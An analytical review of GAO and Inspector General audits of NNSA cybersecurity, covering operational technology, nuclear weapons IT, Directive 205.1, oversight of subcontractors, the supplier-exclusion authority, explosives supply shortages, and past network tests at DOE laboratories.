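Two outside studies also examined the security of NNSA's operational technology. In January 2020 the JASON group, a panel of independent scientists, gave NNSA 13 recommendations, and officials said the guidebook addressed them. In March 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, completed a study of five sites and concluded that NNSA did not appear to have an enterprise-wide approach to securing operational technology. It also cited evidence that the Office of Information Management, which ran the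 initiative, might be severely understaffed.

The initiative also lacked a clear budget. Officials had not written a business case, which agencies typically use to justify funding for new work. NNSA had split its fiscal 2023 funding request for operational technology between two offices, and officials could not say how much the initiative would receive. The request covered training, technical tools and one additional employee. For fiscal 2024, officials hoped to inventory the equipment and hire two more people, but they expected a funding cut.

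The officials told GAO they hoped its report would help them get more money, so they had a reason to emphasize the shortage. But the Institute for Defense Analyses had also found signs of understaffing, and one more employee is a small increase for an inventory of 200,000 devices.

In June 2023 GAO published a follow-up on NNSA's progress in listing its equipment and assessing the risks. NNSA had asked each site to start with its most critical capability, break it down into component systems, assess those systems, and find ways to reduce the risks. At Y-12 the priority was the equipment for making and certifying weapons materials and components. Most sites began with a single system or component as a learning exercise. Each assessment started with a three-day event and could take up to a year.

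| Site | Progress by May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nevada | Had broken down its most critical capability, assessed each system and identified ways to reduce the risks |
| Los Alamos and Y-12 | Had assessed selected systems or components, but did not address how to reduce the risks |
| Kansas City, Livermore, Pantex and Savannah River | Had started an assessment |
| Sandia | Had not started; likely to begin in September 2023 |

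Nevada had gone furthest in this practical work, but in 2022 it had one of the two lowest scores for its continuous monitoring strategy. The two results concern different environments, so they do not contradict each other, but they suggest that a site's documents are a poor guide to how much work its staff are doing.

The assessments covered a tiny part of the equipment. GAO noted that the Kansas City figure of 46,000 left out building control systems, and officials expected the estimate to change. Because each assessment could take up to a year, NNSA could not examine every device this way and would have to choose the most important ones.

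### Electronics inside nuclear weapons

Current weapons contain relatively little digital technology, but NNSA plans to put more into new designs. By March 2022 it had fully implemented one practice for nuclear weapons IT, assigning roles, and officials said they were working on four others. It had taken no action toward the remaining practice, establishing a risk management strategy.

Officials argued that DOE's orders, NNSA's directives and the internal system for managing weapons work already served as a strategy. GAO disagreed because NIST treats policies and processes as material for a strategy, not a substitute for one. The directives GAO reviewed also lacked several required elements, including a method for assessing risk and a plan for responding to it. GAO said that without a strategy, NNSA probably lacked an organization-wide understanding of how much risk to a weapon it would accept.

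This work had more support than the work on operational technology. It had a written roadmap from July 2020 and a dedicated division from October 2021, and NNSA requested $48.9 million for the division's program in fiscal 2023, some of it for weapons-related operational technology. NNSA had planned to finish applying NIST's framework by March 2022, but in May officials expected the work to continue into 2024 and attributed the delay to difficulty hiring.

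The 2023 follow-up casts some doubt on the one "fully implemented" rating, which GAO based on the roles that NNSA had assigned to leaders in its Office of Defense Programs. GAO later reported that NNSA's November 2021 analysis of its weapons modernization programs had found significant ambiguity about who was responsible for cybersecurity risk at headquarters and the sites. In 2022, NNSA ran four exercises to clarify these responsibilities, in which experts took a fictional weapon through its life cycle. Senior leaders could have had formal titles while the people below them were unsure who made which decision.

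In May 2023 NNSA still had no official definition of nuclear weapons IT and therefore no inventory of it, although it had detailed information on every component in its weapons. The exercises also showed that NNSA lacked realistic models of how an attacker might target a weapon, and officials said they were developing one.

Officials had done preliminary reviews of some older weapons and judged that these weapons generally contained little nuclear weapons IT at risk. NNSA had approved a tailored version of the risk framework for the W80-4, a weapon in development. The program for the W87-1, also in development, was still considering how useful the requirements would be.

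### Replacing Directive 205.1

In its September 2022 reply to GAO, NNSA tied seven of the audit's nine recommendations to a new version of Supplemental Directive 205.1, its baseline cybersecurity rule. A delay to the directive would therefore delay most of the promised changes.

An earlier version of the rule, NNSA's *NAP-14.1D, Baseline Cyber Security Program* (2012), already called for an organization-wide approach to managing risk. NNSA's July 2017 directive supplemented DOE Order 205.1B, according to NNSA's *SD 205.1, Baseline Cybersecurity Program*. DOE had replaced that order with 205.1C by the time of the audit, and it issued the next version, *DOE O 205.1D* (2024), five months before NNSA finished revising its directive.

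NNSA postponed its target date three times during the audit, from December 2020 to June 2022. In May 2022, it showed GAO a draft but could not give a new date. The draft did not specify how often NNSA and its contractors must review their risk and monitoring strategies, although GAO had identified out-of-date strategies as a problem.

In its September 2022 reply, NNSA promised the directive by April 30, 2023, and said it had been waiting for the Institute for Defense Analyses study. In April 2023 it moved the date to October, and in May officials again could not give a date. By then, according to GAO, NNSA had not fully implemented any of the nine recommendations. In March 2023, NNSA's deputy administrator had paused revisions to all agency guidance while NNSA reconsidered how it managed contractors. The pause probably contributed to the delay.

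NNSA issued the new version, 205.1A, in September 2024, almost four years after its first target date. GAO reported that it covers operational technology and nuclear weapons IT as well as ordinary computers. Future auditors could therefore use it to score contractors in the two environments that GAO left out in 2022.

The new directive then had to be added to each contract. At Los Alamos, a January 2025 contract modification (Department of Energy, 2025) replaced the 2017 version with 205.1A, about four months after NNSA issued the directive. DOE's revised order had taken about five months to be added to the same contract, as a later modification shows (Department of Energy, 2025).

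### What GAO accepted as proof

The table covers the first six recommendations. The other three concern subcontractors.

| Recommendation | What GAO asked NNSA to do | What GAO accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish revising Directive 205.1 and review it at least every three years | The new directive, September 2024 |
| 2 | Direct its information office and the contractors to adopt complete continuous monitoring strategies | A revised cybersecurity program plan (May 2024), the new directive and multi-year program guidance (both September 2024) |
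| 3 | Direct them to assign all the risk management roles in NIST's guidance | The same three documents |
| 4 | Direct contractors to maintain complete risk strategies and review them every year | The same three documents |
| 5 | Identify the resources needed to secure operational technology | A business case from February 2024, and officials' report that a monitoring capability they had piloted was now part of the budget process |
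| 6 | Establish a risk strategy for nuclear weapons IT with all the elements in NIST's guidance | A strategy document from September 2023 |

The closures are reasonable given how GAO worded its recommendations. It asked NNSA to "direct" the contractors on three points and to "identify" resources on another, and written instructions and a business case satisfy those requests. GAO had found missing and outdated documents, and NNSA produced new ones. The documents also have practical value, because once a requirement is in the contract, NNSA can judge the contractor against it.

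Recommendation 6 is harder to match to the evidence for closing it. GAO asked for a strategy containing all the elements in NIST's guidance, and NNSA promised one with "appropriate" elements. When GAO closed the recommendation, it said the strategy "incorporates elements of NIST guidance" but did not say whether it contained them all. The closure may still be proper under GAO's rules, but it does not prove that the strategy is complete.

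For recommendations 2 to 4, GAO reported that NNSA had told the contractors what to do. It did not report whether Kansas City and Nevada had written their monitoring strategies, whether Savannah River had begun reviewing its risk strategy every year, or whether Sandia had added a method for assessing risk. The auditors may have seen such evidence without mentioning it. But the closure notes contain no new scores for the contractors, so they don't justify changing the May 2022 ratings to "fully implemented".

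Written requirements may also not have been enough, because organizations did not always follow them. Savannah River's contractor left its strategy unreviewed for more than five years, although federal guidance called for a review every year. NNSA let its directive go past the three-year limit in its own policy. A clearer rule therefore addresses only part of the problem.

The business case for operational technology set out the resources NNSA needed, but GAO did not report whether NNSA received the money or hired the staff. The closure note also does not mention whether the sites had finished listing their equipment. The monitoring capability is the most concrete item in the table because it involves equipment that can observe a system, but GAO relied on officials' accounts of it and did not say how many sites used it.

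Evidence that security works could include records showing that a site checked its controls on schedule, found a fault and repaired it, or results from testers who tried to get into a network.

### Later checks of the same practices

DOE's Inspector General has found weaknesses in some of the same areas since the audit. According to ExchangeMonitor's *Inspector General says NNSA fixed some weaknesses in unclassified cyber program* (2025), an August 2025 report evaluated unclassified cybersecurity at 29 DOE locations between January 2024 and May 2025. Programs and sites had closed 19 of the Inspector General's 63 recommendations from 2024, leaving 44 open. Weaknesses remained in areas including risk management and continuous monitoring, partly because some sites had not fully developed their policies, ExchangeMonitor reported.

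The review covered locations across DOE, left out classified systems, and began eight months before NNSA issued its new directive, so these figures do not directly test that directive. The review does show that weaknesses in continuous monitoring remained somewhere in the department while NNSA was completing the documents that satisfied GAO.

DOE and its auditors also disagree about when a recommendation is finished. DOE counts one as closed when it believes it has taken the right corrective action. Its *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting*, in the fiscal 2027 budget request, lists the recommendations that GAO and the Inspector General considered open on October 1, 2025. DOE had marked many of them as closed.

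The 2022 audit is not on the list, which is consistent with GAO's record that it had closed all nine of the audit's recommendations. The list does include a recommendation from GAO's 2019 audit of cybersecurity risk management across federal agencies, which assessed similar practices. DOE says it completed that work in June 2021, but GAO still considered the recommendation open more than four years later. GAO evidently does not close a recommendation just because DOE says the work is done, so the nine closures are stronger evidence than DOE's word alone.

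The same list includes two recommendations from a 2023 Inspector General report on Los Alamos's unclassified cybersecurity program. The Inspector General considered both open in October 2025, a year after NNSA issued the new directive. The Department of Energy says it completed the corrective work that December.

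## Contractor interviews and procurement records on subcontractors and suppliers

During the 2022 audit, three of the seven M&O contractors told GAO that they had no duty to monitor their subcontractors' cybersecurity, although their contracts required them to ensure that subcontractors followed NNSA's rules. Subcontractors' own computers may hold sensitive information about the weapons work. GAO also found that DOE had been able since 2013 to exclude a risky supplier without telling it why, but had never used this power as of August 2019.

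GAO based these findings on interviews, contracts, evaluation plans and purchasing records. This evidence can show that a contractor misunderstands its duties or that an agency is not using one of its powers, but not whether a hacker has copied a subcontractor's files or a supplier has tampered with a part.

### What the contractors said about subcontractors

In interviews and written answers, representatives of all seven contractors told GAO that they met the requirement to ensure compliance by putting cybersecurity provisions in their subcontracts. They differed in what they did after a subcontractor signed.

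| Site | Contractor's account of its monitoring |
|---|---|
| Sandia; Pantex and Y-12 | Monitored subcontractors frequently or was setting up a process to do so |
| Livermore | Monitored some services every year or at another set interval, and planned to do more |
| Los Alamos | Had no contractual duty to monitor, but asked for security plans and held follow-up interviews |
| Kansas City | Had no contractual duty to monitor, and concentrated on protecting NNSA's systems |
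| Nevada | Had no contractual duty to monitor, and did not need to, because subcontractors did sensitive work on the site's own systems |

GAO did not report a corresponding answer from the contractor at Savannah River.

The three contractors that denied the duty differed in practice. Los Alamos's representatives said they lacked the resources to check every vendor, so they prioritized subcontracts that involved classified networks or sensitive information. That is a form of monitoring, and it may have covered the most important firms.

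Kansas City's representatives said that NNSA tightly controlled their budget and that they had to choose which risks to address to stay within it. They said the senior NNSA information system official at the site made those choices or took part in them. If their account is accurate, a federal official helped set priorities that left out subcontractors' systems.

Kansas City also depends heavily on outside firms. According to GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2016), the site makes or buys more than 100,000 parts a year, including about 85 percent of the components in a typical nuclear weapon. It had raised the share of nonnuclear components it bought from outside suppliers from about 54 to 70 percent. NNSA officials at the time considered Kansas City and Sandia the leaders in managing supply-chain risk. A site can evidently check the parts it buys well and still pay little attention to its suppliers'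 computer security.

If Nevada's subcontractors handle sensitive information only on the site's systems, a break-in at a subcontractor's office should expose less of it. But GAO could not confirm that NNSA had accepted this arrangement. The site's cybersecurity program plan did not mention it. The contractor's representatives said other documents did, but they did not give GAO any.

GAO treated the requirement to "ensure" compliance as a duty to monitor, and NNSA agreed to remind the contractors of it. The contractors' narrower reading is hard to defend, because a contract clause obliges a subcontractor to protect its systems, but the M&O contractor does not know whether it has done so unless somebody checks. Their reading has some basis, since "ensure" does not specify how often to check a subcontractor or by what method.

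Contractors' statements that they do not monitor subcontractors are probably more reliable than claims of frequent monitoring. A contractor gains little by telling auditors that it does not do something they think its contract requires, although it may exaggerate a shortage of money. A contractor that claims frequent monitoring has an interest in appearing diligent, and GAO did not report how thorough any contractor's checks were.

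NNSA had limited ability to check these accounts. In August 2021 it identified 12 subcontractors that had supplied information technology goods and services in fiscal 2020, but the list covered only those of the contractor for Pantex and Y-12. GAO had described a similar gap in 2016, when DOE's procurement database recorded the department's direct purchases but not the M&O contractors' suppliers. If DOE suspected a firm, it could search its own contracts but had to ask the M&O contractors whether they used the firm.

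### Why the annual evaluation did not correct the problem

NNSA could have used its annual performance evaluations to show contractors it expected them to supervise subcontractors. In March 2019, GAO reported that 21 of the 24 DOE and NNSA annual evaluation plans it reviewed contained no explicit criteria for managing subcontractors. DOE officials replied that the M&O contractor is responsible for completing the work, regardless of who performs it.

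This argument is reasonable for work the government can inspect on delivery, because a subcontractor's late or defective part hurts the M&O contractor's own performance. It is weaker for security, because a subcontractor can deliver a good part on time even if an intruder has copied the part's design. GAO had recommended explicit criteria partly to give contractors another incentive to manage their subcontractors well.

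NNSA's answers on cybersecurity changed during the 2022 audit. In March 2021, officials in its Office of Acquisition and Project Management confirmed to GAO that they did not assess how contractors oversaw subcontractors' cybersecurity. At a later meeting, a senior official said that NNSA would start doing so immediately. In January 2022, officials in the same office could not say whether it had started, and they produced no document containing a criterion for this oversight. They argued that the existing criteria were sufficient because NNSA already judged whether contractors delivered effective information systems and cybersecurity.

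Evaluators could have considered subcontractors under that general heading but were not required to, so a contractor could earn a good rating for its own network without anyone asking about its subcontractors.

### Recommendations 7 to 9

The audit's last three recommendations address these gaps. GAO gave the first two priority status and has since closed all three.

| Recommendation | What GAO asked NNSA to do | What GAO accepted |
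|---|---|---|
| 7 | Make clear to M&O contractors that they must monitor subcontractors' cybersecurity | Program guidance from December 2022 and the revised Directive 205.1 from September 2024 |
| 8 | Add criteria on this oversight to the annual evaluation of contractors | The December 2022 guidance |
| 9 | Require third-party validation of contractors' and subcontractors' cybersecurity in Directive 205.1 | The revised directive |

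The evidence for recommendation 7 closely matches what GAO requested. NNSA told contractors in its 2022 guidance that they were responsible for validating their subcontractors' compliance, and added in its 2024 directive that they should run an ongoing monitoring program for all subcontractors. Once that text is in its contract, a contractor can no longer plausibly argue, as Kansas City, Los Alamos and Nevada did, that it has no such duty. The new text does not solve the shortages of money and staff that Kansas City and Los Alamos described.

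The evidence for recommendation 8 is less direct. GAO explained that the evaluation process uses a broad performance statement, that program guidance supplies the details, and that the guidance now covered subcontractors. The revised directive also requires NNSA to include subcontractor oversight in the annual evaluation. But GAO did not cite an evaluation plan that contained this criterion or a performance report in which NNSA had applied it. Even a poor mark might barely affect the contractor's fee at a site such as Livermore, where cybersecurity has no separate weight.

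Recommendation 9 has the largest gap between request and evidence. GAO wanted an outside party to verify the security measures, so that NNSA would not have to rely on what contractors and subcontractors reported. In an April 2022 draft of the directive, NNSA had proposed two such requirements. Contractors and subcontractors would have had to do the following, counting from the date the requirements entered the M&O contract:

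- Within 18 months, obtain third-party certification that they followed NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of requirements for protecting sensitive unclassified information.
- Within 24 months, obtain third-party verification at the "advanced" level of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the Defense Department's program for checking its own contractors.

The two requirements overlapped, because the Defense Department had largely adopted NIST's publication. The second also depended on the Defense Department's certification program. The department had planned to pilot the certification on up to 15 purchases in fiscal 2021 but included it in none, partly because of delays in approving assessors. It suspended the pilot in November 2021 to revise the program. GAO doubted that NNSA's contractors could meet the second requirement until the Defense Department had made more progress.

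When GAO closed the recommendation, it said that the 2024 directive requires M&O contractors to pass baseline cybersecurity requirements on to subcontractors and to run a documented monitoring program. A designated federal official and NNSA's chief information security officer must approve the program. GAO did not mention third-party validation. The directive may also require certification, but GAO's explanation does not establish that it does.

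An outside assessor examines whether a firm's defenses meet the standard, whereas federal officials approve the M&O contractor's plan for checking them. If the directive has no certification requirement, NNSA still depends on the contractors to carry out that plan, and the 2022 interviews showed how differently they had understood the previous rule.

### The power to exclude a supplier

Attackers may steal from an honest subcontractor whose network is weak. A supplier can also be dangerous because a foreign government controls it or can tamper with its products. DOE and NNSA documents warned that a counterfeit or sabotaged component could make a nuclear weapon malfunction, and that an adversary could reach classified information through the department's information technology purchases.

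In December 2013, Congress gave the Secretary of Energy an enhanced procurement authority to deal with such suppliers. The Secretary can exclude a supplier from a purchase by DOE or NNSA, refuse consent for a management and operating contractor to use it, or direct the contractor to exclude it. The Secretary can withhold the reasons, and the supplier cannot challenge the decision in federal court.

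Federal agencies have other ways to reject a supplier, but using them can force an agency to reveal what it knows. An agency may refuse to buy from a firm it does not consider "responsible". NNSA officials told GAO that they would probably have to explain such a decision, and that the firm could protest it. An agency can also suspend or debar a firm from federal contracts, but officials said agencies usually do so after public indictments or convictions. The enhanced authority is most useful when the evidence comes from secret intelligence.

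The law applies to "covered systems". These include nuclear weapons and their components, items for designing, making and maintaining them, nonproliferation systems, and national security systems, such as computers that handle classified information. Before acting, the Secretary must:

1. Obtain a risk assessment that shows a significant supply-chain risk to a covered system.
2. Determine in writing that the action is necessary to protect national security and that no less restrictive measure is reasonably available. To withhold the reasons, the Secretary must also find that disclosure would be the greater risk to national security.
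3. Notify the relevant congressional committees within seven days of that determination, and summarize the risk assessment and the alternatives considered.

The Secretary must also warn other federal agencies that may face the same risk, as far as national security permits.

The law defines "supply chain risk" as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system or part to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2019) notes that the law does not define how serious a risk must be to count as "significant". Poor security at a supplier would probably not be enough unless DOE could show how an adversary might use it against a covered system.

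### Why DOE had not used the power by 2019

GAO's 2016 review found that DOE had not used the authority or set up a process for using it. DOE had not decided how staff would collect the information for a risk assessment and bring it to the Secretary. NNSA told GAO that use of the authority "should be rare" because existing methods could deal with most cases.

This argument was strong in the case of purchases by M&O contractors, which buy most of the parts for covered systems. The contractors are not federal agencies and do not have to follow all the same procurement rules. They can generally reject a potential supplier without giving a security reason. They can also end a subcontract for their own convenience, although they usually have to pay some compensation and sometimes need NNSA's consent. If DOE's intelligence office learned of a supplier's connection to an adversary, it could tell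 the contractor, which could then choose another firm.

A contractor that quietly drops a supplier may protect only its own site, whereas the enhanced authority requires the Secretary to warn other agencies. The informal method also relies on the intelligence office knowing which contractors use the supplier, and DOE's own database did not contain that information.

By 2018, NNSA had considered using the authority once. It believed a foreign government had compromised a supplier of information security products, and it took the first steps toward deciding whether to exclude the firm. According to GAO's *Nuclear Supply Chain* (2018), before NNSA reached a decision, the Department of Homeland Security ordered agencies in September 2017 to stop using certain products from the supplier, and Congress then banned the supplier's hardware, software and services across the government.

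NNSA officials identified other possible uses, mostly in purchases that NNSA makes directly, which accounted for less than 10 percent of its budget. One example was the portable radiation monitors that NNSA installs abroad to detect radioactive material crossing borders, because some of the contracts required local vendors. Another was equipment for the office that transports weapons-grade nuclear material within the United States.

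In 2019, officials added software companies with ties to foreign countries of concern, whose products might let outsiders into systems that hold sensitive information. They nonetheless told GAO that they were unlikely to use the authority against them, for two reasons:

- **Approval took too long.** Only the Secretary could approve an exclusion, and several senior officials would have to review the case first. One senior procurement official thought this could take six months or longer, which might hold up the purchase.
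- **Each exclusion covered one purchase.** NNSA could remove a supplier from a particular competition, but the decision would not affect the supplier's existing contracts or stop it from bidding again.

These objections are credible because a software company may supply many sites, so excluding it from a single purchase would leave most of the risk in place. But DOE had also been slow to seek a remedy. In 2016, NNSA promised to finish assessing possible uses of the authority and share the results with Congress by the end of that year. It later moved the date to October 2018 and then to the end of 2019. The authority expired in June 2018, before the assessment was finished, and Congress revived it that August.

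GAO's evidence on this point came from officials' explanations and NNSA's draft plans. It shows convincingly that DOE had not used the power and why officials disliked it, but not that a dangerous supplier remained in the weapons complex as a result, since contractors could have dropped such a supplier by other means.

### The 2021 amendment and later use

GAO recommended in 2019 that DOE formally tell Congress what changes it wanted. NNSA sent its proposals to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2020, more than three years after it had originally planned to finish the assessment. Congress amended the authority in January 2021, and GAO attributed the change to NNSA's action on GAO's recommendation.

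The amendment addressed both objections. It let the Secretary delegate the power to the head of NNSA or, for the rest of DOE, to the department's senior procurement executive. It also created a "special exclusion action", which can bar a supplier for up to two years from any new DOE or NNSA contract or subcontract related to a covered system. This falls short of what NNSA officials had wanted, because it does not remove a supplier from existing contracts. The amendment kept the requirements for a risk assessment, a written determination and notice to Congress.

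Congress has since extended the authority to December 31, 2028, and moved it to a different part of the US Code. PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Procurement Authority to Manage Supply Chain Risk*, an unofficial copy of the current text, includes the two-year exclusion and the power to delegate.

DOE explained the amended authority to its contracting officers in a September 2021 letter, *Chief Information Officer's Supply Chain Risk Management Program*. The letter also describes a separate 2018 law that lets the Secretary exclude risky suppliers of information and communications technology. That law covers ordinary information technology as well as national security systems, and its definition of supply-chain risk includes the extraction of data. DOE officials had asked for the nuclear authority to cover more computer systems, and the 2018 law meets much of that need.

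DOE treats the use of either power as equivalent to a national security finding and recommends that contracting officers first get government lawyers to agree. It supplies model clauses for contracts in which an officer "reasonably anticipates" using one of these powers. The nuclear law allows a source to be excluded under an existing contract only if the contract already contains a clause on supply-chain risk, which an officer who did not foresee a problem may have left out. The special two-year exclusion has no such condition, so it may be easier to use.

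According to the letter, DOE's information office also screens suppliers. A rapid assessment gives a product or vendor a preliminary risk score, and a more detailed review then uses questionnaires based on NIST guidance to estimate the remaining risk. The reviewers consider finances, cybersecurity, foreign interests, geopolitical factors and compliance with rules. Contracting officers can use this program or an equivalent one, and can require M&O contractors to screen subcontractors in the same way.

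In the 2022 version of the *Chief Information Officer's Supply Chain Risk Management Program*, DOE again described both powers but did not report having used either. There appears to be no public record of DOE using the nuclear authority since 2019. This is weak evidence that DOE has never used it, because the notice to Congress can be classified, the Secretary must keep notices to suppliers and agencies confidential, and the supplier may never learn the reason for the decision.

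GAO's regular reviews of the authority have also ended. The law originally required GAO to report on it every year for five years, but a December 2019 law removed that requirement, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Enhanced procurement authority to manage supply chain risk*. GAO can still choose to examine the authority, but its last dedicated review came out in August 2019, before Congress fixed the problems that NNSA officials had blamed for its disuse.

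### Shortages of parts and materials

NNSA also uses "supply chain risk" to mean the risk of shortages. GAO's latest reviews deal mainly with shortages, which have different causes and remedies from spying or sabotage.

| Risk | Example | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from a subcontractor | An intruder copies sensitive files from the firm's network | Monitor the firm; require independent certification |
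| Sabotage or spying through a supplier | A part or program contains hidden malicious code | Check the supplier's foreign connections; exclude it |
| Shortage | The main producer of a material cannot meet demand | Build up stocks; find more suppliers |

In March 2025, GAO reported on the supply of explosives for nuclear weapons. Each weapon needs high explosives to compress its plutonium core and start the nuclear reaction. GAO examined the supply-chain maps and lists of risks that NNSA had compiled for 11 key explosives products and counted 66 risks, such as problems obtaining materials and manufacturing the products. Officials said the risks could delay the modernization of existing weapons and the production of new designs.

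The Holston Army Ammunition Plant shows how a shortage can arise without hostile interference. Holston is NNSA's major supplier of certain explosive materials, but its main customer is the Defense Department. Demand was at a record high because of US support for Ukraine and the refurbishment of nuclear weapons, and some of Holston's material did not meet NNSA's specifications. NNSA had stockpiled scarce materials, identified new domestic suppliers and begun working with the Defense Department to make explosives at a second military site.

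GAO compared the explosives program with eight leading practices for managing supply chains, which it had previously used to assess risks to information technology and semiconductors. The program fully or substantially followed five and partially followed three. GAO recommended that NNSA improve its process for reviewing suppliers' risks, train staff to manage supply-chain risks, and write a strategy for maintaining supplies that covered all the risks it had identified. The existing strategy dealt with infrastructure and materials that had only one supplier. NNSA agreed with the recommendations.

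The figure of 66 comes from NNSA's own records, so it depends on which risks NNSA noticed and how finely it divided them. A longer list might indicate a weaker supply chain or a more careful review. The figure also covers only explosives, so it doesn't show whether NNSA buys safe software.

Two days later, GAO published a review of NNSA's whole industrial base, which includes suppliers, facilities, transport and workers. NNSA leaves most risk management to M&O contractors and at least 80 working groups, while a headquarters office coordinates them. GAO interviewed representatives of two contractor sites and seven working groups. They described using commercial software to check existing suppliers and anticipate disruptions, and contractors also scored risks by likelihood and severity. Officials said this decentralized approach lets them respond more flexibly.

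Some of this work also relates to espionage and sabotage. When a foreign buyer proposes to acquire a US company, contractors and working groups can assess how the sale would affect the weapons complex. NNSA's headquarters office requests these assessments to support the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that reviews certain foreign investments for national security risks. The committee can then seek legal agreements with the companies to reduce those risks. Contractors can also avoid suppliers they consider too risky.

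Measures against hostile suppliers can make shortages worse. If only one firm makes a part, excluding it may stop production until NNSA finds or develops another source. The enhanced procurement authority does not provide a replacement, so NNSA is better able to act on a warning about a supplier if it has already found alternatives.

Congress requires NNSA to report the risks to its industrial base, how it ranks them and what resources it needs to address them. NNSA reports this mainly through its annual plan for maintaining the nuclear stockpile. GAO found that the plan described some key risks only briefly and identified none as priorities. Officials told GAO that more resources or tools would help with some risks, but the plan did not list those resources or tools. GAO recommended that NNSA give Congress complete and clear information on its risks and needs, and NNSA agreed.

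## Technical tests of laboratory computer networks

In three audits published between 2000 and 2009, GAO tested laboratories' computer systems instead of relying only on documents and interviews. Its testers cracked passwords at civilian research laboratories and found weaknesses in both the unclassified and classified networks at Los Alamos. DOE's Inspector General has since found similar problems, including missing software patches, default passwords and excessive access rights, at sites it does not name.

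GAO's tests are too old to describe the laboratories' networks today.

### Civilian research laboratories, 2000

GAO's *Information Security* (2000) describes authorized attempts to break into unclassified research systems at four unnamed laboratories. At DOE's request, the department's own incident-response team made the attempts from outside, while GAO set the scope and monitored the work. GAO technicians also tested one laboratory from the inside. A surprise test might have found more, since DOE knew about the tests in advance and laboratory officials agreed on which systems to include.

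One laboratory had two connections to outside networks with no limits on incoming traffic. Its main internet gateway restricted only two of the many internet services, and flaws in some of the others could have given an intruder access to more than 200 systems. Two laboratories relied heavily on intrusion detection software. The software eventually detected the testers, but they still obtained detailed technical information about most of the systems at those sites. It also could not stop someone who logged in with a stolen password, and compromised passwords were involved in as many as 60 percent of serious incidents at the laboratories.

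Some user accounts had no password, and the testers cracked the passwords on others with a widely available tool. Some of the weak accounts were on computers that many other machines trusted, so an intruder who got into one could move directly to the machines that trusted it. A hacker had already done this in June 1998, gaining control of 40 to 50 accounts on more than 30 machines at one DOE laboratory. The laboratory had to cut off internet access and change passwords, which took a week.

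Some of the results were good. Several laboratories had reduced the number of outside connections their machines accepted, and several required strong proof of a user's identity. GAO judged that two of the four had taken steps that would stop many casual attacks from the internet.

GAO blamed the weaknesses largely on DOE's lack of an effective department-wide security program. It asked ten laboratories for records on 20 major systems. Seventeen of the systems had no security plan, 19 had no risk assessment of their own, and none had a record of formal approval for use. DOE's field offices were responsible for checking compliance, but officials at two of them said they had not done so. One office cited a 1995 headquarters memo that had suspended the reviews until DOE could try out a new method, and said nobody had told it what the new method was. Six of the eight laboratories that supplied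 more than one audit report still had deficiencies that auditors had found repeatedly.

DOE generally agreed with the recommendations but objected that GAO had taken many of the problems from DOE's own reports of 1998 and earlier. GAO replied that it had relied mainly on tests from late 1999 and 2000, and it deleted two minor references to older results. DOE also argued that separate risk assessments did not suit its closely interconnected systems. GAO had the stronger case, because managers at one laboratory who relied on a laboratory-wide assessment did not know about the weaknesses in their own systems and had done little to fix them.

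### Los Alamos's unclassified network, 2008

Eight years later, GAO examined a single laboratory, Los Alamos, in more depth. For *Information Security* (2008), auditors looked for exploitable weaknesses in the part of the laboratory's unclassified network that held sensitive information. The network had more than 25,000 devices and over 13,000 users, and held export-controlled data, controlled nuclear information and employees' personal records.

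Los Alamos required users to log in with a token, a PIN and a one-time code. Once logged in, however, users could create a simple password as another way to access shared files and e-mail. Staff shared default passwords for some network equipment and managed internal firewalls over unencrypted connections. The laboratory often scanned its network for known flaws, but the scans left out databases. GAO's tests found outdated database software and unpatched applications. The laboratory had also not installed a critical operating-system patch.

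GAO also found that 688 foreign nationals had access to the laboratory's unclassified network in May 2008, including 301 from countries that DOE classed as sensitive, such as China, India and Russia. NNSA's deputy chief of information security questioned why any foreign nationals had access. Laboratory officials replied that these employees needed the network for their jobs and that some had skills that were hard to find in the United States. The laboratory had already reduced the number with remote access. GAO accepted that some access was legitimate and recommended reducing it further where appropriate.

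As in 2000, GAO named an incomplete security program as a key cause. The laboratory's June 2007 risk assessment left out weaknesses that its own tests had found. DOE's independent oversight office had reported eight weaknesses in December 2006, and Los Alamos had set 63 milestones for fixing them. By August 2007, 26 were overdue. A month later the number had fallen to 11, but the laboratory had not submitted evidence that it had properly completed the rest.

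Los Alamos officials said they lacked money. The laboratory had spent about $51.4 million over seven years to protect the network, and for fiscal 2008 it wanted about $1 million more than the $7.7 million NNSA allocated. NNSA officials said the laboratory had not justified its requests with proper assessments of threats and risks. GAO faulted both sides for having no satisfactory method of linking budgets to risk. The $1 million shortfall also does little to explain the shared default passwords, since changing them usually costs little.

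NNSA, rather than the laboratory, replied formally and agreed that considerable work remained. The Secretary of Energy had already ordered the contractor to correct its security failings by December 2008, after a subcontractor's employee took classified material from the site. NNSA expected some of GAO's recommendations to take longer because they were more complex. In January 2009, NNSA accepted all 11 public recommendations and 41 technical ones in a restricted GAO report. Because those 41 are not public, outsiders can see what kinds of weakness GAO found but not how widespread most of them were.

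### Los Alamos's classified network, 2009

Los Alamos keeps its classified network separate from its other systems. At the time of GAO's *Information Security* (2009), the network had more than 3,900 computers and devices, and about 3,800 people used it to simulate the performance of nuclear weapons. It could hold information classified up to Secret Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons secrets. GAO's auditors tested five connected systems that were critical to the weapons work and found weaknesses in five areas.

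| Area | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Identifying users | The laboratory did not always manage passwords securely |
| Authorizing access | Users had more access than their jobs required, and systems had more services than they needed |
| Encryption | The laboratory did not always follow NNSA's policy |
| Auditing | The laboratory recorded logins but missed other events |
| Software configuration | The laboratory had not effectively dealt with certain vulnerabilities |

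GAO put specific examples and 21 further recommendations in a classified report, so readers of the public version cannot tell how serious each weakness was. An outsider would have had difficulty exploiting the weaknesses because the laboratory had taken steps to isolate the network, but GAO was concerned that a knowledgeable insider could.

The laboratory also did not mark the classification of individual files on the network or keep an inventory of them, so it did not know how many classified documents of each type the network held or whether anyone had opened them without authorization. Los Alamos had been moving material onto the network because its best-known security incidents had involved removable disks and drives. The move made losing a disk less likely but put more information within reach of an insider with excessive access.

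GAO's tests found many vulnerabilities that the laboratory's own tests had missed. The laboratory had found 104 weaknesses in its tests of the five systems but had not yet written plans to correct them.

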